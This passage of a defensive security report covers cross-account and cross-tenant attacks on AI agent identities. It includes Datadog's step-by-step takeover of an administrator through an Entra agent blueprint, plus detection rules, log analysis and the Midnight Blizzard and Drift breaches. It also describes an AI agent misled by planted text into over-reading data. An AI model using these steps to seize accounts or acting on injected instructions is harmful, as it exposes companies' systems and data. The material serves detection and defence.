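The detector might have missed Unit 42's tool for two reasons. First, Google's client libraries ordinarily get tokens from the metadata server, so a detector that reported every token request would flag most working agents. The word "anomalous" in the finding's title suggests that Google filters out normal requests, but Google doesn't explain how. Second, the tool requested all the information about the machine at once instead of only the token, and a detector that looks for the narrower request might miss it.

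The detector probably doesn't cover the Ray route, because the finding refers to an agent on Agent Runtime and a Ray cluster is a different kind of resource. When the detector fires, the finding has low severity by default. The retailer would have to raise the finding's priority for projects that still use the default service agent, where a stolen token can open every bucket.

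## Microsoft Entra agents that share a blueprint across tenants

Microsoft Entra can give every AI agent its own identity, as Google Cloud can, but an Entra agent has no credentials of its own. All agents created from the same blueprint sign in with the blueprint's credentials, even in different tenants. Anyone who can add a password to the blueprint can therefore act as any of those agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part series by a monitoring company's research team, explains this design and demonstrates how an attacker could use it to take over an administrator's account in a second tenant.

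### Four objects in two tenants

In Datadog's example, a company has a corporate tenant and a subsidiary with its own tenant. The corporate tenant publishes a blueprint named People Team Agents. The subsidiary uses it to create an agent that helps employees who are locked out of their accounts. This arrangement can include four kinds of object:

| Object | What it does | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
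| Blueprint | Defines the agents and holds their credentials | The publishing tenant (corporate) |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in a tenant and creates agents there | Each tenant that has added the blueprint |
| Agent identity | The account an agent works under, with its own permissions | The tenant where the agent works (here, the subsidiary) |
| Agent user | An optional user account, for example to give the agent a mailbox | The same tenant as its agent identity |

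According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, the blueprint is a type of application object, the blueprint principal and agent identity are types of service principal, and the agent user is a type of user.

When the subsidiary's agent needs to act, the program that runs it uses the blueprint's credential to request a token for that agent from Entra. The program then exchanges this token for a second one in the agent's name, which carries the agent's permissions. Both requests go to the subsidiary's tenant, although only the corporate tenant can manage the credential. The agent's later requests look internal because its identity belongs to the subsidiary.

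The two tenants need no formal relationship. In Datadog's example, an administrator in the subsidiary only had to consent to the blueprint. Compass Security, a security firm that tested the design in May 2026, divides this consent into two steps, one to create the blueprint principal and one to grant the permissions the blueprint requests. Microsoft says that employees can also add a third-party agent through a consent page when they first sign in to it. A tenant that lets employees consent may therefore contain blueprint principals that no administrator chose.

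### How a blueprint differs from an ordinary application

An ordinary multi-tenant application carries the same basic risk, since its developer's credentials work in every tenant that has admitted it. But it has only one service principal in each tenant, while a blueprint can have many agent identities, each with different permissions and possibly an agent user. Datadog Security Labs gives the limit as 250 agent identities per tenant. Microsoft applies a limit of 250 only to outside platforms that create agents without a signed-in user, so its own Copilot Studio can create more.

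An intruder can sometimes take over an ordinary application by adding a credential to its local service principal. With Entra agents, only the blueprint accepted credentials in Compass Security's tests. This prevents an intruder in the subsidiary's tenant from adding a password to an agent, but the subsidiary also can't see or replace the credentials its agents depend on.

A blueprint can also pass permissions to its agents. If the blueprint marks a permission as inheritable and the consuming tenant grants it to the blueprint principal, every agent under that principal receives it. Entra doesn't list inherited permissions on the agent identity, so an administrator who looks only there will miss them. Microsoft says inheritance covers delegated permissions, which let an agent act for a signed-in user. In Compass Security's test, however, an agent inherited an application permission, which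 it could use without a signed-in user.

Every blueprint principal can create agent identities, and the tenant can't revoke this permission. According to Microsoft, the only ways to stop a principal from creating agents are to disable it or remove it from the tenant.

### How Datadog took over an administrator

Datadog's attack had several preconditions:

- The attacker controlled a user in the corporate tenant with the Agent ID Administrator role, which can manage every agent and blueprint there.
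- The subsidiary had added the People Team Agents blueprint and used it to create an agent, named Temporary Access Agent.
- The agent could list the subsidiary's users and issue a temporary access pass for any of them.
- The subsidiary presumably allowed its administrators to sign in with these passes.

The agent's most important permission was UserAuthMethod-TAP.ReadWrite.All, which let it issue temporary access passes. These short-lived credentials replace both a person's password and their multi-factor authentication. The agent needed the permission to help locked-out employees, but it also let the agent issue passes for administrators. Without this or a similarly powerful permission, the attacker could still have entered the subsidiary's tenant but could not have taken it over through this agent.

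Datadog Security Labs first added a secret (a password for programs) to the blueprint. The blueprint had no agents in the corporate tenant, so the attacker looked for other tenants that might use it. A guest account in the corporate user list contained the subsidiary's domain name, which was enough to look up the subsidiary's tenant ID.

The new secret worked in the subsidiary immediately. The attacker signed in as the local blueprint principal, listed its agents and obtained a token for Temporary Access Agent. The attacker used that token to find a user named "globaladmin" and issue a pass valid for eight hours, then signed in as that user. The account had the Global Administrator role, which gave the attacker control of the whole tenant. Datadog compares the result with the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, in which a compromised application in one tenant also led to privileges in another.

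Datadog did not publish log records from the attack. Based on where each event took place and how Entra normally logs such events, the two tenants would probably have had these records:

| Event | Corporate tenant | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds a secret to the blueprint | Audit log | No record |
| The attacker looks up the subsidiary's tenant ID | No record | No record |
| The blueprint principal signs in to the subsidiary | No record | Service principal sign-in log |
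| The attacker lists agents and users | No record | Microsoft Graph activity log, if collected |
| The agent identity signs in | No record | Service principal sign-in log |
| The agent issues a pass for the administrator | No record | Audit log |
| The attacker signs in as the administrator | No record | User sign-in log |

Programs read and change Entra data through Microsoft Graph. The corporate team can see that someone added a secret, but not that the attacker used it in the subsidiary. The subsidiary's team sees an agent issuing a pass, as it is meant to, without seeing the new secret that let the attacker control it.

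### Who can add a credential

The Agent ID Administrator role is only one way to control a blueprint. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to see which roles, owners and Graph permissions could change agent objects, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and users with the AI Administrator role could also add credentials to a blueprint. Programs with either the AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All or the AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All Graph permission could do the same.

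In these tests, the Cloud Application Administrator role had no control over agent objects, although Microsoft lists it as a role that can manage agent identities. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reports that the Agent ID Administrator role, which is intended only for agent objects, allowed its holders to take over other service principals as well.

A developer who creates a blueprint becomes its owner. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a tenant setting can let any user create a blueprint. The security of a powerful agent may therefore depend on how well an ordinary employee's account is protected.

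Microsoft blocks some dangerous permissions for agents, but many remain available. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, Entra blocked 97. The firm classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. With one of these, a blueprint's owner could add a secret, sign in as an agent and make themselves a Global Administrator.

The permission Datadog used to issue passes isn't one of the six, so an administrator can't rely on that list being complete. In July, Datadog Security Labs reported that agents could still hold permissions of this type.

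#### A blueprint the attacker publishes

An attacker can persuade an administrator to accept the attacker's own blueprint instead of breaking into a publisher's tenant. Compass Security created a blueprint that requested a powerful permission and sent a consent link to an administrator in another tenant. After the administrator agreed, the attacker could create an agent in that tenant. The agent inherited the permission and used it to add a credential to an existing application.

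This attack required an administrator's consent and the name of a real user in the victim's tenant. The attacker needed the name because every new agent must have a sponsor, a person accountable for it. The attack should leave more evidence for the victim than Datadog's attack did. The victim's audit log should show the new blueprint principal, the new agent and the credential added to the application.

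### The credential-update event

In Datadog's scenario, the corporate team has the earliest chance to detect the attack. According to Datadog Security Labs, adding a credential produces an audit record with the activity "Update application – Certificates and secrets management". Ordinary applications produce the same record, so the team has to check whether the changed object is a blueprint.

The security company Red Canary has published a full set of logs for such an event. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes an agent, Agent001, that belongs to a development blueprint but adds a secret to a production blueprint in the same tenant. Agent001 can do this because it holds one of the two Graph permissions that Compass Security identified.

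An investigator needs three logs to explain the event:

| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The caller's name, the changed blueprint and the new secret's ID | The network address, and that the caller is an agent |
| Graph activity log | The network address and the caller's permission | That the caller is an agent |
| Sign-in log | That the caller is an agent, and its parent blueprint | What the agent did after signing in |

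The Graph and sign-in records share a token identifier, so the investigator can match them exactly. The audit record has no such link to the other two. Microsoft suggests matching it by the sign-in log's correlation ID, but Graeber's audit and sign-in records have different correlation IDs, so the investigator has to match the audit record by agent ID and time.

Graeber warns that this kind of matching can produce errors, and his example may contain one. The audit record lists the production blueprint as the one changed, but the address in the Graph record contains the development blueprint's ID, so the two records may come from different requests.

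The secret's ID could also help investigators in other tenants, because Entra's sign-in records include the ID of the secret a blueprint used. If the corporate team finds a secret it didn't create, it can send the secret's ID to every tenant that uses the blueprint, and each can search its own sign-in log for it. The corporate team needs to keep a list of those tenants, since Microsoft doesn't notify a publisher when another tenant approves its blueprint.

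### Do audit logs mark agents?

Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether audit logs identify agents. The May 2026 version of a Microsoft guide says audit records have an agentType field and that any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. A June FAQ from Microsoft says audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. The China edition of the guide still described the field in September.

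Graeber's audit record from 7 May supports the FAQ, as it has "notAgentic" for both Agent001 and the blueprint. Graeber suggests Microsoft might not have finished the feature because the product was still in preview, but Microsoft describes the product as generally available by 1 May.

The field may work by now, but a team should test it before relying on it, because searching for agents by this field would have missed Graeber's record. It is safer to take the object's ID from the audit record and look it up in Graph, which returns the object's type.

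Administrators can filter Entra's sign-in logs for agents with "Is Agent" or by agent type, such as agent identity or blueprint. They may have to search all four logs, because some agents sign in as themselves and others act for users.

Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognise the new agent types. One of Microsoft's sample Graph queries looks for the value "AgentIdentity", but Graeber's record has "agenticAppInstance" for the same type. A team writing an automated search should therefore copy the value from its own logs.

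### Finding foreign blueprints from the consuming tenant

The subsidiary can't list the credentials on the People Team Agents blueprint, but it can see which credential the blueprint used to sign in. Datadog Security Labs recommends searching the service principal sign-in log for blueprint principals that used a secret, so the consuming tenant can ask the publisher to switch to a safer type of credential. This search won't find a secret that an attacker has added but not yet used.

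An agent's sign-in usually leaves two records, one for the blueprint principal and one for the agent identity. The fields below come from Graeber's records, in which one tenant owned everything except Microsoft's own services:

| Field | Blueprint principal's record | Agent identity's record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent.agentType | agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal | agenticAppInstance |
| Agent.parentAppId | Not present | The blueprint's ID |
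| AppOwnerTenantId | The tenant that owns the blueprint | Empty |
| ResourceOwnerTenantId | All zeros | The tenant that owns Microsoft Graph |
| ClientCredentialType | clientSecret | federatedIdentityCredential |
| ServicePrincipalCredentialKeyId | The ID of the secret | Empty |

AppOwnerTenantId helps find foreign blueprints. For an agent from People Team Agents, the blueprint principal's record in the subsidiary should contain the corporate tenant's ID. The agent identity's record probably won't, so an analyst has to use parentAppId to find the blueprint and then check who owns it. ResourceOwnerTenantId is less helpful because it identifies the owner of the service the agent called, which for Graph is Microsoft.

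The subsidiary could use these fields in a first-seen rule:

```
In the service principal sign-in log, take each record where
    the agent type is agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal
    AppOwnerTenantId is not empty
    AppOwnerTenantId differs from this tenant's ID

Raise an alert if this blueprint has not used this
    credential ID before

List the blueprint, the owner's tenant ID, the credential type
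    and ID, the network address and the time
```

In Datadog's attack, this rule should have raised an alert when the attacker first signed in to the subsidiary, before they issued the pass. The subsidiary would have had little time to respond and would have needed to ask the corporate team whether the secret was legitimate.

The rule would also alert whenever a publisher replaced a secret during routine maintenance. It would not detect an attacker who stole an existing secret. To detect such an attacker, the subsidiary could look for a new network address or new client software, both of which Entra records. A service principal's sign-in record also includes the number of the network that the request came from. Sahay, who announced the field for Microsoft, suggests using it in custom detection rules.

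Some of the foreign blueprints will belong to Microsoft, because products such as Copilot Studio use the same design. The subsidiary can list these separately after confirming the owner's tenant ID.

### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's service for detecting compromised identities, learns each agent's normal activity and looks for unusual behaviour. In May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections:

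- **Unfamiliar resource access**: the agent tries to reach something it doesn't normally use.
- **Sign-in spike**: the agent signs in more often than usual.
- **Failed access attempt**: the agent tries to reach something it isn't allowed to use.
- **Sign-in by risky user**: the agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra considers risky.
- **Threat intelligence**: the activity matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft.
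- **Confirmed compromised**: an administrator has marked the agent as compromised.

Microsoft described all six detections as "offline", its term for detections calculated after a sign-in rather than during it. Its management guide says that ID Protection "detects six offline risk types", so the detections were probably working, but too late to block the sign-in that triggered them. Datadog Security Labs took "offline" as a sign that they might not be switched on yet.

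The agent detections appear to have the same status now. Microsoft still labelled them a preview in June, and Entra Diff's list of later documentation changes doesn't mention any that became real-time. The list does include a notice that ID Protection for agents will soon require a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. A company with only the Entra P2 licence, which was the requirement in May, could lose access to these detections.

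None of the six clearly fits Datadog's attack. Temporary Access Agent used Graph, which it needed for its normal work. It signed in without a user, and Datadog reports no failed requests by the agent. A few extra sign-ins might not count as a spike. The subsidiary would do better to raise an alert whenever an agent issues a pass for an administrator.

### Stopping an agent whose blueprint is compromised

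The consuming and publishing tenants have different ways to respond:

| Action | Tenant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent identity | Consuming | That agent gets no new tokens |
| Disable or remove the blueprint principal | Consuming | The blueprint can't create agents in this tenant |
| Block all agent identities through Conditional Access, Entra's access policies | Consuming | No agent can get a token in its own name, but blueprints can still create agents |
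| Remove the attacker's secret | Publishing | The secret no longer works for new sign-ins in any tenant |
| Disable the blueprint in all tenants | Publishing | Agents in every tenant that uses it can fail |

The subsidiary should disable the blueprint principal as well as Temporary Access Agent. If it disabled only the agent, the attacker could still sign in as the blueprint principal, create another agent and use any inherited permissions. Microsoft says a blueprint principal can also update the agents it creates, which might let the attacker re-enable the original one. Disabling the blueprint principal should also prevent the blueprint's existing agents from signing in.

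A Conditional Access policy is useful if the team doesn't yet know which agents the attacker controls. Microsoft states that these policies don't apply when a blueprint gets a token to create agents, so they can't replace disabling the principal. A policy aimed at agent identities also doesn't cover an agent acting for a signed-in user. According to Entra Diff, Conditional Access for agents now requires an Agent 365 licence or a package that includes one, so a company should check its licence before planning to use one of these policies in an emergency.

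The publisher can disrupt agents at other companies by disabling its blueprint. In June, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* told administrators to select "Disable" for a blueprint and didn't mention other tenants. Microsoft has since changed the command to "Disable in all tenants" and added a warning that agents elsewhere may stop working. If the corporate team can identify and remove the attacker's secret, it may not need to disable the blueprint. It also has to remove the attacker's access to the administrator account, or the attacker can add another secret.

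Neither tenant can undo the takeover by disabling agents, because the attacker already has a pass for the subsidiary's administrator account and may have created other ways in. The subsidiary has to cancel the pass, end the administrator's sessions and review every change made from that account. Tokens issued to the agent may also keep working until they expire, which took about an hour in Datadog's test.

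Deleting the blueprint principal is a slower option. Microsoft says a background task then deletes the principal's agents and their user accounts, and that administrators can restore them for 30 days. But Microsoft's FAQ says the user accounts remain in the tenant, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them, so a team should check for leftover accounts afterward.

For a new agent, the subsidiary can avoid most of these problems by creating its own copy of the blueprint, as Datadog Security Labs recommends. Its own staff would then control the credentials, and its audit log would record any new secret. This may not be possible for a commercial agent whose supplier runs it from a shared blueprint. In that case, the subsidiary should give the agent only the permissions it would give the supplier.

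## Why trusted access between accounts is hard to tell from an attack

In the cases so far, the access that an intruder could misuse was mostly access that someone had already approved. The retailer's data team trusted the support agent's role, Google gave its service agent a role in the customer's project, and the subsidiary's administrator consented to the People Team Agents blueprint. The argument that such attacks are hard to detect has five premises:

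1. The target's owner allowed the access in advance, so the attacker's requests don't fail.
2. The source's owner and the target's owner each hold only part of the record.
3. The principal's name can change between one account and the other.
4. Legitimate traffic between accounts is heavy, so an attack is a tiny share of it.
5. AI agents vary their calls, so a defender can't easily say what is normal for one.

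The cases support the claims about permissions, records and names, although defenders can at least partly address each of these problems. The claims about traffic and agents' behaviour depend on quantities for which nobody seems to have published measurements.

### Requests that don't fail

If planted text leads the support agent to read the whole order table, AWS approves every request, so a rule that counts refused requests won't detect the attack.

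An intruder who has just stolen an identity often doesn't know what that identity can do, and may find out by trying. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a study of CloudTrail logs, gives its detector the error code of each request, because an "access denied" error means something different from a badly formed request. This helps only if the defender can see the errors, and AWS doesn't log a denied cross-account role assumption in the target account, so the data team would miss these attempts. An agent that follows planted instructions also has less need to explore, since it already has tools that work.

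The target's owner can block some misuse. On AWS, the owner can set up a data perimeter, a set of rules that accept a valid credential only if the request also comes from a trusted account or network. If an intruder copied the agent's credentials to a machine outside the perimeter, AWS would refuse the requests, and the refusals would be a useful warning.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 55% of organisations on AWS had a data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. Most wrote the rules on individual resources such as storage buckets. Only 2.3% used service control policies and 0.4% used resource control policies, the two kinds that can cover many accounts at once. The 55% is probably too high, because Datadog counted any policy containing one of a list of conditions, such as a limit on the caller's network address,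 and a policy like that can still admit an intruder. No perimeter would stop an agent that follows instructions planted in text it reads, because its requests come from the right network.

Permission in advance also helps the defender, because every trust relationship exists as a policy or a local identity that an administrator can list, and there are far fewer of these than there are requests. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the average organisation had 10.2 AWS roles that trusted known software suppliers, for 2.4 suppliers. The median organisation had three such roles for two suppliers, which a security team could review in an afternoon.

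The review would sometimes be worthwhile. In the same data, 10% of supplier integrations could read all the data in the account or take the account over, and 2% of the roles didn't require an external ID. That is much lower than the 37% in Praetorian's older survey, but that survey looked at how suppliers implemented the ID, whereas Datadog looked at whether customers' roles required one. Datadog's count leaves out roles that let a company's own accounts access one another, which are probably more numerous. A list of trust relationships also shows only which access exists, not who is using it today.

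### Two owners, two logs

AWS acknowledges that tracing a role's activity across accounts means matching logs from several of them. A company can solve most of this problem for its own accounts. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends collecting the audit logs of all other accounts in a log archive account, so that the security team can write its alert rules once instead of installing tools in each account. Most companies on AWS have the foundation for this, since Datadog found that 96% of them use AWS Organizations, the service for managing accounts together. That figure doesn't measure how many collect their logs in one place, or how many have switched on data-level logging, which the archive needs in order to include reads of the order table.

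Central logging doesn't help when the two accounts belong to different companies. A customer can't list the credentials on its supplier's Entra blueprint, and only Google has the audit logs of the projects it owns. The supplier may notice that someone has broken into its systems, but it often can't see what the intruder then does in each customer's account. The two companies have to tell each other what they find, which takes time and requires one of them to notice something first.

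### One role, several users

When the support agent assumes OrderReader, the data account's log attributes the reads to OrderReader. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* warns that logging "can be complicated" when a principal assumes a role in another account. A patient investigator can still trace the reads to the agent, but an automated detector often learns what is normal for each name in the log. If the support agent, a nightly sales report and two analysts all use OrderReader, the detector learns a single baseline from their combined activity and may miss a change in the agent's behaviour.

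*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* deals with this by using the credentials in the AssumeRole record to trace each event back to the account that started it. When the available data doesn't allow that, the method uses the principal ID in the event itself. This will often happen when a target account has only its own log, and the detector then profiles the role instead of the agent.

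Persistent identity fields, such as the source identity on AWS and the agent's full name on Google Cloud, are a better answer where companies use them. But the caller chooses the source identity, so it's weaker evidence than a field the provider fills in. The system described in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which investigates intruders who touch decoy storage, links records only by network address, access key, principal and bucket. AWS supplies all four, and the system deliberately ignores anything the client can set. An investigator could similarly use the source identity to find the agent quickly, then confirm the link with the access key ID.

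### How much legitimate traffic is there?

Nobody seems to have published a count of cross-account role assumptions at a real company. The nearest figure comes from Truu, a vendor whose product reads CloudTrail logs. Truu estimates that a large enterprise with more than 100,000 users generates between 1 million and over 100 million events a day, but it doesn't explain the range, which is too wide to be of much use. The estimate also covers every kind of event, most of which presumably stay within one account.

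People who write detection rules report that trusted access between accounts interferes with detection. Splunk, which makes log analysis software, warns users of its rule for role assumption abuse that role assumption calls "can be very noisy" because they are the standard way to reach other accounts. detection.fyi's *AWS STS Role Assumption by User*, a published detection rule, advises security teams to review high-volume roles and add trusted patterns as exceptions. An agent that looks up orders all day would be an obvious candidate for an exception, but that exception would also cover an intruder using the agent's credentials.

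Splunk has also withdrawn a whole group of rules for cross-account activity. Splunk's *Analytics Story* gives only the reason that every rule in the group had been deprecated, which doesn't show that the rules were too noisy.

Research on synthetic data can't show how well a detector would work on a real company's logs. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses 8,500 synthetic CloudTrail records, only 60% of which represent normal activity. In a real company's log, that share would be very close to 100%. A detector can therefore do well on the synthetic records and still produce more false alerts than a security team can handle.

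### One hostile role assumption among 200,000

The problem is the low base rate, meaning that attacks are a tiny share of the events a rule examines. In an invented example, a company has 200,000 role assumptions a day, one of them hostile, and a rule detects 90% of hostile role assumptions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The rule would raise about 200 false alarms a day and at most one correct alert.

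```
False alerts a day    199,999 x 0.001       = about 200
True alerts a day     1 x 0.9               = 0.9
Precision             0.9 / (0.9 + 200)     = about 0.45%
```

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about one in 220 here, and the team has to investigate the false alerts to find the real one. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a rule that caught all of them would have a precision of only 0.5%. For half the alerts to be real, the rule could flag no more than about one harmless role assumption in 220,000.

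The number of false alerts also depends on whether the team applies the rule to each log record or to each session. Listing a storage bucket and fetching two files can produce eight or more CloudTrail records, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys*. If every session in the example contained eight records, applying the rule to each record would produce about 1,600 false alerts a day instead of 200. Grouping records into sessions first avoids this.

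A first-seen rule alerts only when a combination of source account, role and target account appears for the first time, which is much rarer. Suppose the company sees two harmless new combinations each day, for example because a team has launched a new system, and there is a 50% chance that the attacker uses a new combination.

| | Rule that judges every role assumption | First-seen rule |
|---|---|---|
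| Chance of detecting the attack | 90% | 50% |
| False alerts a day | About 200 | 2 |
| Precision | About 0.45% | 20% |

The first-seen rule's alerts are far more likely to be real, but it misses half the attacks.

One attack a day is also an unrealistically high rate. If the company had one a year, the rule that judges every role assumption would produce about 73,000 false alerts that year and have a 90% chance of detecting the attack. The first-seen rule would produce 730 and have a 50% chance. Both would have a precision well below 1%, but the first-seen rule is more practical because it would produce only two alerts a day, which someone can properly investigate.

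Vendors already offer rules of this kind. Datadog's *New AWS account seen assuming a role into AWS account* records for seven days which accounts assume roles in the customer's account, then alerts on new ones. If an intruder is already active during those seven days, the rule treats the intruder's account as normal. The rule also checks only the calling account, so it wouldn't alert if the support account assumed a second role. Splunk's *Detection* describes a rule that alerts the first time a role in a different account is used, but Splunk labels the rule experimental and not fully tested.

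The 50% in the example is the least reliable number because it depends on the type of attack. An intruder who assumes a role from their own AWS account will almost always create a new combination, but one who steers the support agent into reading too many orders never will. If nine in ten attackers used only existing combinations, the rule's precision would fall to about 5% and it would miss 90% of attacks.

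### Do agents weaken baselines?

A baseline is a description of normal activity that a detector compares with later activity. For example, Datadog's *Anomalous number of assumed roles from user* builds a baseline of a user's role assumptions and alerts if the user tries to assume an unusual number of different roles. An agent that uses a separate narrow role for each tool might use three roles on a quiet morning and twelve during a busy afternoon. The rule would either alert every busy afternoon or treat anything up to twelve roles as normal, which would let an intruder try several roles unnoticed.

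This claim rests on how agents work in principle. It seems plausible, but there appears to be no published data to support it. A useful study would run the same detection rule on AI agents and conventional programs in real accounts, then compare the false alarm rates.

An agent's varied behavior may weaken baselines less than it seems to. Employees' activity varies too, and companies still use baselines for them. An agent is harder to profile than a nightly job but may be easier to profile than a system administrator. The support agent can choose the order and number of its calls, but the company's policies limit which accounts and tables it can reach. The wording of its queries has little effect on a detector that tracks which accounts the agent enters, and the agent has no reason to enter the finance account, no matter how unusual a customer's question is.

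Redeploying agents could also weaken first-seen rules. If a rule identifies each agent by its principal, every redeployment on Google Cloud looks new. If this raised the number of harmless new combinations from two a day to ten, the precision in the example would fall from 20% to about 5%. A rule that used the source project's number instead of the principal's full name would avoid most of these alerts, but it couldn't tell one agent in the project from another.

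An intruder may also deliberately stay within the baseline. One of the simulated attacks in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* keeps its request rate within 80% of the user's normal rate while it gradually copies data. A busy agent with a wide normal range would make such an intruder hard to detect.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state group, Midnight Blizzard, had read the email of Microsoft employees, including senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January. The group was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about it.

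In a longer report published on 25 January, Microsoft (2024) explained that the group had guessed the password of an account without multi-factor authentication in an old test tenant. The group made only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts, and sent them through home internet connections to avoid attention. In the test tenant, it took control of an old application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It then created more applications, added a new user in the corporate environment to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes.

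In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024), a researcher at the security firm SpecterOps, explains how the group probably crossed between the tenants. The application was defined in the test tenant but also had a service principal in the corporate tenant, so a credential the group added to the definition would work in both. Robbins inferred this from Microsoft's description, which doesn't say exactly how the group took control of the application.

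Microsoft found the attack by reviewing audit logs and activity in Exchange Web Services, a programming interface for email, and by using what it already knew about the group, Midnight Blizzard. The useful evidence came from the mailboxes, at the end of the attack. Microsoft doesn't report any alert when the attackers crossed between tenants, even though it owned both. Few companies know Midnight Blizzard as well as Microsoft does, so another victim might have taken longer to find the attack. Microsoft warns that the group changed its network addresses too often for a list of known bad addresses to work.

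In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached its source code. By March, Microsoft (2024) had evidence that the group was using information from the stolen emails to enter other systems, including some source code repositories. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive that the US cybersecurity agency issued on 2 April, states that the group had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft.

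Midnight Blizzard's crossing closely resembles Datadog's demonstration with an Entra blueprint, but it involved no AI agent. Midnight Blizzard was also more conspicuous after crossing than a misled agent would be. It created a user in the corporate environment, used that user to let its own applications in, and granted those applications a powerful role. An agent that reads too many orders makes no such changes. Microsoft now recommends a rule that alerts when anyone grants that role.

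Reviewing existing trust between tenants might have prevented the attack. Robbins advises administrators to list every application with powerful permissions in their tenant and check whether another tenant owns it. By his reading of the attack, such a list at Microsoft would have included the old test application before the group found it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI agent that chats with visitors to companies' websites. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen Drift access tokens to export large amounts of data from these companies' Salesforce systems from 8 to 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might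 have been affected.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the breach. The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. When Salesloft published these findings in September, CyberScoop pointed out that the company hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

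On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had at first believed that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline (all times are in UTC):

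| Time in August 2025 | What the intruder did in Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of data |
| 13th, 19:33 | Studied the structure of the support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, then looked up the system's usage limits |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
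| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases from a new network address |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job |

The export took just over three minutes. Cloudflare believes the intruder looked up the usage limits to stay below them and avoid detection.

Cloudflare didn't notice this at the time. Salesloft detected a problem in Drift, and on 20 August it and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens. Salesloft hasn't said what drew its attention. The two companies told Cloudflare on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft because other log entries remained after the export job was deleted. The records it needed were already in its own Salesforce system, so divided logs don't fully explain the delay. Cloudflare says that logs of connections between different suppliers' products can be difficult to capture,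 but that security teams must have them.

The intruder's logins were also easier to distinguish from Drift's than the argument about trusted access suggests. Salesloft says that all Drift traffic should come from a published set of addresses, and that a successful connection from anywhere else is suspect. The first Cloudflare login came from an address on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses. Restricting Drift's token to the published addresses would have blocked that login, and an alert on unfamiliar addresses would have given Cloudflare almost five days' warning before the export. Checking addresses suits a supplier's software, which normally connects from a few fixed places. It would have been much less useful against Midnight Blizzard, which hid its activity by connecting from ordinary home users' addresses.

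The Drift theft is a close real-world match for an attack with stolen agent credentials. The agent and the AWS environment holding its tokens belonged to one company, and the stolen data belonged to someone else. The target was a Salesforce system rather than another cloud account, but Larsen and colleagues saw the intruder look for ways into cloud accounts too, by searching the exported data for AWS access keys and passwords. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all, but found no sign that the intruder had used them.

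The intruder took Drift's tokens and ran their own queries without needing the language model, so the theft provides no evidence about agents that vary their calls. If the intruder had planted text that made Drift itself fetch the support cases, the requests would have come from Drift's published addresses, and an address check would have let them through.

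## Detection rules for agents, by lateral movement technique

An address check would probably have caught the Drift intruder on the first day, but it would miss an agent that follows planted text. A defender needs several rules, each aimed at a different way of crossing an account boundary, and a method for combining their alerts. ATT&CK's techniques are a convenient way to organise the rules, but none of those below distinguishes an agent steered by an intruder from one doing its job.

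### Six techniques that fit

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version of ATT&CK is 20, released on 13 October 2026. For company systems, it contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release adds techniques focused on AI, but the six techniques that best describe access between accounts are older and apply to any principal.

| Technique | Number | Tactics | What the intruder does |
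|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts | T1078.004 | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation | Uses an existing cloud identity |
| Trusted Relationship | T1199 | Initial Access | Enters through an organisation that already has access |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token | T1550.001 | Lateral Movement | Uses a stolen token instead of logging in |
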